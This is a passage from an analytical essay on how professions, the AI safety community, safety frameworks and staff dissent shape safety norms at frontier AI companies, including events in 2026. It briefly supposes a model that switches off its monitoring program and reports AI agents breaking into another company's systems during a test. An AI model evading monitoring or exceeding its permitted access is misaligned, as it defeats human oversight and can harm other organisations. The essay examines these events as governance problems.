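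Responsible AI practitioners are even further from being a profession. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They found seven different occupations, from data scientist to policy analyst, and no standard route into them. The official American list of 923 occupations included neither machine learning engineers nor AI ethics managers.

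Rismani and Moon also cite a writer who considers bravery the most important quality in an AI ethicist, because ethicists may have to take responsibility for harms that no regulation covers. Structural engineers may need bravery too, but they also have the support of a licensing board and a law.

Members of established professions sometimes work directly with AI companies. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, healthcare experts who worked with AI developers worried that the developers' concern with speed and profit conflicted with medical ethics and standards of patient care. The experts' norms came from outside the company, and their professional identity didn't depend on its approval.

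### A proposed code for safety research

AI development lacks a code for research claims, such as a claim that a training method makes models less deceptive. Navaie (2026) proposes one in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The code is meant to let outsiders check how researchers reached a claim and challenge it. It would not certify that a system is safe, which Navaie thinks no finite set of tests could show.

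The code has eight principles. Among other things, researchers would have to:

- register their plans in advance and release their data and code, unless this would be dangerous
- report failures and negative findings, along with funding and conflicts of interest
- match the strength of each claim to the evidence
- get at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim
- keep an up-to-date record of what they don't know.

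The requirements increase with the stakes. An exploratory idea would need only labeled guesses, disclosed conflicts of interest and a simple record of uncertainties. A claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. If our engineer's company justified its release by claiming that the model never interferes with monitoring, the company would have to report her handful of runs.

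Companies could object that publishing everything would help criminals or competitors, so Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with sensitive parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee would decide what to withhold and record its reasons. Its members would sign a public log entry under their own names, and anyone could appeal. Like a structural engineer's seal, the signatures would make particular people answerable for the decision.

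Navaie's evidence that the field needs such a code is preliminary. He checked ten alignment papers himself and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share of papers in the field that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure also excludes replications published after the original paper. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations properly, though, so their authors were willing to admit uncertainty.

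In a separate trial, raters scored eight papers against the code, and their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This suggests that different people can apply the scoring system similarly, but it doesn't show that research done under the code would be more reliable. The paper also describes the eighth principle in two ways, as careful habits of reasoning and as relevance to decisions, and Navaie would need to resolve this before anyone could enforce it.

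Even an improved version of the code would give the field only some of a profession's powers. Navaie expects journals, funders and laboratories to apply the code, so a researcher who ignored it might lose a publication or a grant. She would not lose the right to work, and a journal can't stop a company from releasing a model. He also recognises that a laboratory that adopts the code alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoid. Laboratories may all wait for each other to adopt it first, as in Bicchieri's account of norms.

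### What three fields bring into companies

AI companies hire people trained in machine learning, information security and responsible AI. These fields have different norms about failures and whom to tell about them.

Machine learning researchers have traditionally published quickly, shared code and compared models on public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). NeurIPS, a leading conference, asks authors to complete a checklist about whether others could reproduce their results. These habits make exaggerated claims easier to catch. But benchmarks mostly reward average performance, which a handful of bad runs among thousands barely changes. Navaie points out that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but the remaining 0.1% might contain the failure that a safety researcher most needs to find.

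Employers can also override the habit of publishing. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size or training data, citing both competition and safety. Many of the people who built GPT-4 came from a field where it would once have been unusual to omit such details.

Security specialists pay more attention to rare failures, since an attacker needs only one way in. Under their well-established norm of coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair and then makes the flaw public. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret forever and would have less reason to fix it.

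Coordinated disclosure is harder to apply to AI models. A software company can usually repair a specific piece of code, but nobody may know which part of a model makes it switch off its monitor. Models from other companies may behave the same way, so it isn't obvious whom to tell. The practice also developed mainly for people outside the company. If our engineer published a flaw in her employer's model after 90 days, she would probably break her contract.

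Responsible AI specialists ask who might be harmed, preferably before anyone builds the product. They use impact assessments, fairness tests and documents such as model cards, which describe what a model is for and where it performs badly. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners said Google's *People + AI Guidebook* helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked. Other teams rewrote items from published fairness checklists to fit their own work, so the practices changed a little as they spread between companies.

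A field's priorities can differ from the public's. In one survey reviewed by Deng and colleagues, AI practitioners were more likely to prioritize fairness over performance, while the general public was more likely to prioritize safety and privacy. A company that follows its specialists' standards may still overlook what its users care about most.

As usually applied, these norms conflict over what our engineer should do with her result. A machine learning researcher might want to publish it once she can reproduce it. A security specialist would keep it private until there was a fix, and a responsible AI specialist might want to consult the people it could affect. Navaie's levels of disclosure are partly an attempt to combine the first two approaches by letting trusted outsiders check a result that isn't yet safe to publish.

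### How companies grow alike

Norms can also reach a company through other organisations. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three routes by which organisations in the same field become similar.

**Coercion** is pressure from the law or from organisations that a company depends on. Deng and colleagues describe German practitioners whose employers had formal requirements for explaining a model's decisions. The requirements came from regulation, clients' demands and the companies' own policies. A company that needs its clients' business may find their demands as hard to refuse as legal ones.

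**Imitation** is most likely when organisations are unsure what to do and copy another that seems successful or legitimate. Safety frameworks are a plausible example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three link dangerous capabilities to stronger safeguards. But governments were also asking AI companies to publish safety policies during those months, so imitation was probably not the only cause.

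**Professional training** makes organisations alike because they hire people who studied the same things and belong to the same networks. A researcher who had to complete reproducibility checklists as a student may expect similar reporting wherever she works. People also learn after they are hired. A study in the review by Deng and colleagues found that practitioners picked up responsible AI skills from mentors, peers and groups of people doing similar work. Many other papers in the review recommend that universities teach ethics as part of computer science, which would strengthen the influence of professional training.

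How a company came to adopt a practice affects what would end it. A company that runs a fairness test only because a law requires it may stop if the law changes, and one that copied the test from a rival may stop when the rival does. If its staff learned the test as part of doing their job properly, they may keep running it even after the law changes and the rival stops, at least while they have the time and permission.

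DiMaggio and Powell thought organisations could become more alike without becoming better. Companies can copy a popular practice because it makes them look responsible, as Meyer and Rowan had argued a few years earlier. If every AI company used the same list of safety tests, they could all miss a behaviour that wasn't on it.

### Where practitioners' awareness came from

Deng and colleagues provide the best evidence on which of these influences reaches ordinary staff. In their review, they examined how people in industry first recognised that responsible AI existed and mattered to their organisation.

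In the United States and the United Kingdom, awareness often began with company policy and public debate. Several interview studies quote practitioners who realised the subject was important when their employer introduced internal policies on it. In continental Europe, where awareness was consistently higher, people more often mentioned regulation, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Australian practitioners pointed to their government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles, so official guidance could have an effect without legal force.

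Local working traditions also had some influence. One study linked German practitioners' attitudes to the country's works councils, which give employees a say in how a company is run. In a Norwegian study, people stressed involving users in design, a practice with a long history there. Several studies in Asia described technically trained staff who were enthusiastic about progress and gave responsible AI less importance, often because their organisations put innovation first. But only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia, so they are weak evidence about the region as a whole.

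The findings are a reason not to overestimate the influence of outside professional communities. Several leading frontier AI companies are American, and the American studies mostly point to the employer and public debate. If the same is true of catastrophic risks, researchers may learn to take those risks seriously more from company policy than from their field. But the review covers mostly older and less powerful systems, and staff who chose to work on frontier AI safety may have been thinking about the dangers long before any employer mentioned them.

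Awareness is also much weaker than a norm, and the law may direct it towards the risks that the law covers. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys in the review that compared concerns, and Deng and colleagues link this to the strength of existing privacy rules.

People also don't always know where an idea began. An engineer who says she learned about fairness from company policy may be right, but the specialist who wrote the policy may have learned about it at an academic conference. So professional communities could have a large effect on a company even if most of its staff have never heard of them.

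## The AI safety community as a source of company norms

The AI safety community has probably influenced frontier companies indirectly. Some of its members helped design the companies' safety policies, so an engineer may follow a rule that began in the community without knowing the community exists.

Many of the AI safety community's ideas come from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. A growing part of the movement came to think that preventing human extinction would do the most good, because so many people could live in the future. They saw advanced AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction.

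### Where newcomers pick up its ideas

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University, examines how the community recruits people and passes on its ideas. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the team began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund supported. The fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, until his company went bankrupt later that year. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, the team concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community. They analysed four of its "core sites": online community-building, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

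Newcomers often find the AI safety community through career advice and web forums. The advice site 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by how important they are, how easily people can make progress on them and how few people already work on them. AI risk ranked well partly because hardly anyone worked on it. The site's job board has listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK government, so students who become worried about AI risk there can also look for jobs.

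Members forecast when AI will match people at most kinds of work and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Ahmed said the community has its own polling organisations, whose figures reach journalists and policymakers. Forecasts can affect company norms because they change what seems reckless. An engineer who expects superhuman AI in three years has more reason to investigate an odd test result than one who expects it in thirty.

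Members post much of their research on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. The research gives people a shared vocabulary. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned philosophers' worries into five technical problems. One is "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising an AI system when people can't check everything it does. Our engineer, whose model switched off a monitoring program, could use the term to explain why she is worried and to find colleagues who would want to know.

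In a prize competition, a sponsor chooses a question, offers money and picks the judges. People who have never met anyone in the AI safety community may then spend weeks on a problem the community cares about, as the community frames it. In 2022, for example, the non-profit Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas about how to get an AI model to report what it knows.

The study shows how ideas spread, but not what a company's staff do with them just before a release. Because it started from one effective altruist's grants, it may also overstate how united the community was around effective altruism. The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. The issue's editors, quoted in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), thought a few rich industrialists were limiting what computer scientists could publish, so the paper's critical stance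 is unsurprising.

Ahmed nonetheless described most of the people she had interviewed as very earnest. Others she knew wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. They wanted somewhere to discuss these risks without people laughing at them. This suggests the community may influence people as much through companionship and approval as through its arguments.

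### How much its members agree

The AI safety community is close, but it may be more divided than outsiders would guess. That was the impression of the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts that the research non-profit FAR.AI published in 2024.

The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven people accepted, at least in part, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly like the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Some worried more about extreme inequality or a slow collapse of human institutions than about a takeover. The interviewees also disagreed about the community's mistakes. Their answers included relying too much on theory, being too insular, ignoring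 policy, calling for a pause, and supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race.

These numbers are minimums, because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone. The interviewer also chose people partly to get a range of opinions, which would exaggerate the disagreement. But nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and very pessimistic organisation, was available, so the interviews missed at least one camp. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI somewhat seriously.

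Given the interviews, the term "epistemic community" fits a little less well. Haas's definition requires shared beliefs about causes as well as shared values, and these people were all worried about the disaster but had no shared theory of how it would happen.

Disagreement about how AI could cause harm may limit which norms the community can pass on. People who fear an AI takeover and people who fear terrorists using AI can both support testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. But the interviewees disagreed about whether the danger came mainly from the big companies' models or from models that anyone can download. A company that asked the community whether to let people download its model would therefore get conflicting advice.

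### Routes into the companies

Anthropic's founders and early employees brought the community's norms with them. Many of those employees were also effective altruists, according to Nolan. Two of the community's main donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, invested in the company's first funding round. Google DeepMind's links to the community are older. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in the early 2010s the company gave people who wanted to build AI for humanity's benefit more freedom and resources than a university could.

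Career advice influences company norms mainly by sending companies people who already hold the community's views. Those views may change on the job. Advisers in the community have warned readers that working at an AI company could lead them to take the risks less seriously, simply because of the people around them.

Grants and fellowships affect who has the right experience to apply for jobs at AI companies. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with close ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. A few similar donors fund much of the training for new researchers, including the MATS programme, which pairs them with mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Companies that hire from MATS get people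 who have learned from the community's mentors which problems matter.

Funders can also change what a field counts as expertise. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) studied effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. One of the three interviewed 46 people in effective altruism and related movements between 2016 and 2021, and the team later added 15 interviews about AI safety. They found that effective altruists often trusted their own rankings more than those of established experts. For example, health campaigners had used the label "neglected tropical diseases" to set some illnesses apart from malaria, which got more money. An effective altruist analyst with no background in the field put malaria back on the list because he thought it was underfunded too. Effective altruist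 donors had more influence in AI safety, where far fewer established experts could disagree with them.

Friendships keep these connections going after someone is hired. Transformer says it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends at a frontier company or in their own office. Our engineer might share a house with someone who tests models for a non-profit. Her contract probably forbids her to discuss the odd result with her housemate, but she may still wonder what the housemate would think if it later came out that she had kept quiet.

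People in the community also punish each other for breaking its norms. When three people from an organisation that did forecasting and tested AI models were involved in a new start-up, *casebash's shortform* accused them of using what they had learned to "cash in on the AI boom". The post warned that such organisations would have to hire more carefully and that people would share information with them less freely. This is close to a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Members expect each other not to use the community's knowledge to speed up AI, and anyone who does can lose trust and perhaps jobs. But the evidence here is one forum post, and the three may never have accepted that norm.

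The companies also influence the community. In recent years many new researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called this surge misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right about the cause, an engineer who learns to favour interpretability during a fellowship and then joins Anthropic is partly bringing the company's own preferences back to it.

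### From a proposal to a broken promise

The community's clearest contribution to company practice is the rule that dangerous capabilities should trigger safeguards. Under this rule, a company first describes how a model could cause severe harm and decides what capabilities would make that harm realistic. It then tests new models for those capabilities. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add certain safeguards before it goes further, or stop if it can't add them.

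METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives examples from each company. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, says it introduced the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, and METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier companies. They could design a rule and argue for it but had no power to make anyone follow it.

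Anthropic adopted the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. This gave it most of the control over the policy's terms, including which dangers to cover, where to set the thresholds and who would judge the tests. It also promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. ARC Evals still had influence as an ally because many of Anthropic's staff valued its approval.

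OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish one too, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only 12 companies had published one, so at least eight of the 20 had not.

METR counted how many of the 12 policies contained each part of the original idea:

| Part of the policy | Policies that include it |
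|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a released model | 12 |
| Some kind of oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

METR has an interest in the success of a policy it helped invent, but it quotes the companies' own words, so readers can check the counts. Companies were most willing to copy the parts that let them continue development. All 12 promised safeguards for released models, while four gave no conditions under which they would halt development. Governments could get companies to promise a document but let them decide what it contained.

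The companies also changed what the rule covered. Most thresholds were about what a model could help people do, such as making a weapon or attacking a computer network. Only three of the 12 companies listed misalignment or loss of control among their main risks, so our engineer's result might not count under most of the policies.

Part of the rule has since become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain the thresholds they use to spot catastrophic risks. Companies still write their own frameworks, but California's attorney general can now sue a company that ignores its framework.

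In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Shaya Zarkesh worked at the company from October 2024 until about August 2026, first as a researcher and later leading an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he blames competition for the change. He thinks Anthropic's leaders made it very hard to justify any decision that might cause the company to fall behind.

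There is a reasonable case for dropping the promise. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, the world might end up with the same dangerous models and one fewer company trying to make them safe. Bicchieri's account would lead us to expect this problem, because most people follow a social norm only if they think enough others will, and a promise to pause whatever competitors do is much more demanding than such a norm.

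Still, the removal shows that Anthropic controlled the norm by then. Its allies had helped create the rule, and many had praised the company for adopting it, but they had no power to keep the promise in the text and could only think less of Anthropic for removing it.

The change doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful in practice. Zarkesh himself says that the company has since delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. But outsiders can't hold a company to slowing down if it hasn't promised to.

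### Anthropic loses some of its allies

For most of its history, Anthropic counted the AI safety community among its closest allies. But some prominent members openly broke with the company before it went public in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew thought it was "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

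On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems without human help. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was one of them.

Adler was describing people he knew, so his account doesn't show how much of the community agrees with him. Some of the people FAR.AI interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 already had a similar complaint, that supporting the leading companies had been a mistake.

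Anthropic's answer is its "race to the top", which it hopes will make its rivals more careful too. Some of its staff defend their work there while agreeing with the critics about the danger. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He thought that current models carried little risk and that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe.

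Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on how to oversee AI systems, wrote that developers keep developing AI partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible companies. He said he worked at Anthropic because he hoped to make a catastrophe less likely.

So people on both sides of the break have much the same fears, but they disagree about whether someone with those fears should help build frontier AI. This makes it misleading to treat Anthropic and the community as separate groups with different values, since Hubinger and Marks could reasonably claim to belong to both.

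The split also makes outside approval a less useful source of norms. When the community mostly admired Anthropic, an engineer there could please both her colleagues and her outside friends with the same action. Now her outside friends may disapprove of her working there at all. She might ignore them, since they would think badly of her whatever she did about the test result. Or she might decide that reporting it was the least she could do.

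### Does a good example move rivals?

Zarkesh addressed his letter, dated 26 November 2026, to people still at Anthropic. He believes that the company hires altruistic people and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares deeply about the world. He argues that these good motives can themselves lead the company to compromise on safety.

He reasons that to people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks like a way of doing good. They then find it easier to accept compromises that help the company stay ahead. He says Anthropic at first wasn't sure it should do research to make models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

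This reasoning works only if rivals are worse, so people at Anthropic have an incentive to think badly of them. Zarkesh thinks this was true of him. He had seen his work as altruistic, and he found it uncomfortable to consider that it might have made the world worse. After he left, hundreds of conversations, including with people at other companies, convinced him that his view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been "far too cynical", as EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports.

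He therefore doubts that Anthropic can get other companies to follow its example. Anthropic has alienated the people it wants to influence, he wrote, so "it is difficult to lead them by example". He is particularly worried about plans for the companies to slow down together. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies usually keep secret. Zarkesh saw this as an act of good faith that could help companies agree on a shared pace, and he criticised Amodei for seeming to dismiss it. He also admits that a measure based on these figures might happen to suit OpenAI, and that they are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do.

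AI companies that distrust each other can evidently still copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust its leaders, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did. More recently, Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has since signed agreements to do something similar. However, pressure from governments and bad publicity may explain much of this.

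But a company can take these steps, such as publishing a framework or inviting evaluators, without losing much if its rivals don't do the same. If it pauses and its rivals carry on, it could lose its lead, so it first needs to believe that they will pause too and won't cheat when the rules are unclear. Zarkesh's argument is much stronger for steps like pausing, and it fits well with Anthropic giving up its own promise to pause.

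His letter is one former employee's account of other people's motives, and he doesn't show that Anthropic turned down any particular agreement because it distrusted OpenAI. Anthropic's distrust might also be justified. He would probably reply that someone inside the company is badly placed to judge whether it is, because everyone around them has the same reason to believe so.

### Insular, but early

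Zarkesh worries about colleagues who share each other's biases, and critics often raise the same concern about the wider AI safety community. According to Transformer, the community has built its own system outside the universities for training researchers and for funding and publishing research. Many members post their work on the forum LessWrong. They have to win the trust of existing members to join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and the moderators say that working on AI alignment for a living isn't enough.

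According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, one reason safety researchers outside academia gave for not publishing through the usual channels was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Skipping those channels also saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI.

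People who read the same forums and share friends and funders may not notice each other's mistakes. One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to ape-language research from about fifty years ago, when scientists read too much into what the apes did. The researchers wanted better evidence for the risk, though they didn't think it was imaginary. Transformer, the publication this criticism comes from, is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving and so has close ties to the community.

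Insularity could easily weaken a company's safety checks. Suppose our engineer's company asks an outside organisation to review her result. If the reviewers trained in the same fellowship as the company's safety staff, they may find the same things alarming and miss the same problems. Navaie intends his code for safety research partly as a remedy, because it would let outsiders check the community's claims without trusting its members.

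Another criticism is that the community has narrowed which harms count as safety problems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that people often define the field as mainly about catastrophes, and argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. Research on these risks is largely split between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap!* analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers mostly worked with people in their own field, with only fragile links between the two.

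*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that safety frameworks brought this narrow focus into the companies. It says companies designed the frameworks internally, without consulting the public or the communities that AI might harm, and that anti-Black harms play no part in deciding when a company must act. The paper also links the community's ideas to eugenics, drawing on earlier work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Even if that history is right, it doesn't show whether a particular test for biological weapons is useful.

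METR's review partly supports the complaint about frameworks, since only two of the 12 policies, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, mentioned illegal discrimination. Those two show that a framework can cover such harms if a company wants it to, and the other companies may address discrimination in separate policies. But a safety framework can stop a release, whereas Ali and colleagues found that responsible AI staff usually have to rely on persuasion.

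The community's defenders can point out that for years hardly anyone else took these risks seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about the danger in 2003. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". People naturally rely on each other when most of their profession ignores them, so some of the community's insularity probably came from working on these risks before others did.

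Ahmed argued in the podcast, released in the first half of 2024, that AI safety was no longer neglected and that its speculative fears were diverting money and lawmakers' time from harms already happening. She wanted its leading figures to say what society would lose if they were wrong, which is still a fair question. But the fears are harder to dismiss as speculation now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems during a test. The break-in shows that the community was right to want companies to prepare for models that act in ways nobody intended, though it doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction.

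But being right about that doesn't justify leaving out other harms. Suppose our engineer had found instead that the model gave worse medical advice to people who wrote in African American English. At ten of the twelve companies METR reviewed, she would have found nothing about discrimination in the safety framework, and she would have had to persuade the product team to wait.

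## When staff and employer disagree about safety

An employee who wants to delay a release may fail to persuade her manager, the product team and the chief executive, who all want to go ahead. Before this disagreement, it was hard to tell whose expectations she was following, because her company, her team and her field all approved of reporting problems. Once they want different things, she has to disappoint at least one of them, and her choice is better evidence of whom she answers to than anything she said while they all agreed.

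### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and therefore more likely to try voice first.

Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so they no longer complained. The railways had public money and could afford to lose them. An AI company could have a similar problem if its most worried employees resign first, because the people who remain are less likely to object to the next release.

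Suppose our engineer's managers decide to release the model on time despite her odd result. She could respond in several ways:

- **Exit.** She resigns. If she goes quietly, her managers may never connect her departure with the test result. If she publishes her reasons, she combines exit with voice, but she can only do that once.
- **Voice.** She takes the result to the people who advise on releases, uses an anonymous reporting channel, or asks colleagues to sign a letter. She could also tell a regulator or a journalist.
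- **Loyalty.** She stays because she cares about the company. This could make her argue harder, or it could make her trust her managers and drop the matter.

Hirschman also pointed out that leaving an organization doesn't always free people from its effects. Parents who move their child from a bad state school to a private one still live among the state school's graduates. An engineer who fears a catastrophe can leave the company but will still live in a world with its models. That gives her a reason to stay and keep arguing even as the company gets worse. Hirschman thought American officials with doubts about the Vietnam War had reasoned this way and stayed too long.

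### Three earlier disputes

In 2018 Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google said that June that it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. But in February 2025 it removed the pledge about weapons.

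The largest staff revolt at a frontier AI company was in support of its chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Altman was back within five days.

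The letter is the clearest case of loyalty to an employer in the industry's history, though loyalty was probably not the only motive. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Being one of the few who hadn't signed would also have been awkward. Whatever their reasons, staff defeated the board, whose job was to hold the company to its mission, by threatening to leave, which shows that employees' power doesn't always favour caution.

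In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The group asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

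The month before, journalists had revealed that OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports. The 13 signatories were asking for conditions that would allow staff to raise concerns. Beyond that, they could agree on little with the hundreds who had threatened to leave for Microsoft seven months earlier.

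### From February to September 2026

Two researchers left AI companies with public statements in the same week of February. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News. She wrote that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, and that advertising would give the company an incentive to influence them in ways nobody yet knew how to detect or prevent. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and wrote that "the world is in peril".

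The two complaints came from different traditions. Hitzig's would be familiar to responsible AI staff, while Sharma's was closer to the AI safety community's fear of catastrophe. An executive who addressed one complaint would not necessarily have addressed the other.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. Staff then organised a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wrote in September that she was one of 1,386 signatories (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). She guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

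If Wang's guess is right, there were about 14,000 to 17,000 such employees, and at least nine in ten had not signed. In 2023, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees had signed the letter supporting Altman. The comparison is a little unfair, since that letter was about one urgent decision and the petition was about government policy. Some people who agreed with the petition may not have seen it or may have been afraid to sign. But it is hard to conclude from these figures that most staff had put the safety community's demands ahead of their employer's plans.

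On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Several colleagues publicly supported him. One wrote in a private group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another was pleased that he had taken the group chat public. The New York Times reported these messages in an article, republished by The Irish Times, that drew on interviews with a dozen employees across the leading companies.

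Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed Coxon's posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some urged executives to pause development. Two people said colleagues joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they belonged to.

These chats are good evidence that some employees' reference networks include people at other companies. An engineer at Anthropic could find out within an hour what her friends at OpenAI thought of a resignation. The chats may also explain why so many people spoke up at once. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for regulation, said people had long kept quiet because they feared looking too alarmist or extreme. In Bicchieri's terms, many of them may have been willing to speak if they thought others would approve, and the response to Coxon showed them that others did. But the messages don't show how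 common this was, because people who join a chat about AI safety are more worried than average.

That Thursday a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked people who stayed in their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Her request is very close to Hirschman's view that voice works best when the people using it could leave but haven't.

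Executives responded quickly. That week, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on Saturday Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. But the companies had reasons not to slow down. They worried that such an agreement could break competition law, both were planning to sell shares to the public, and Chinese companies were producing competitive models.

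### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the new openness, writing on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). Three weeks later OpenAI had fired him, along with Wang and Mikita Balesni.

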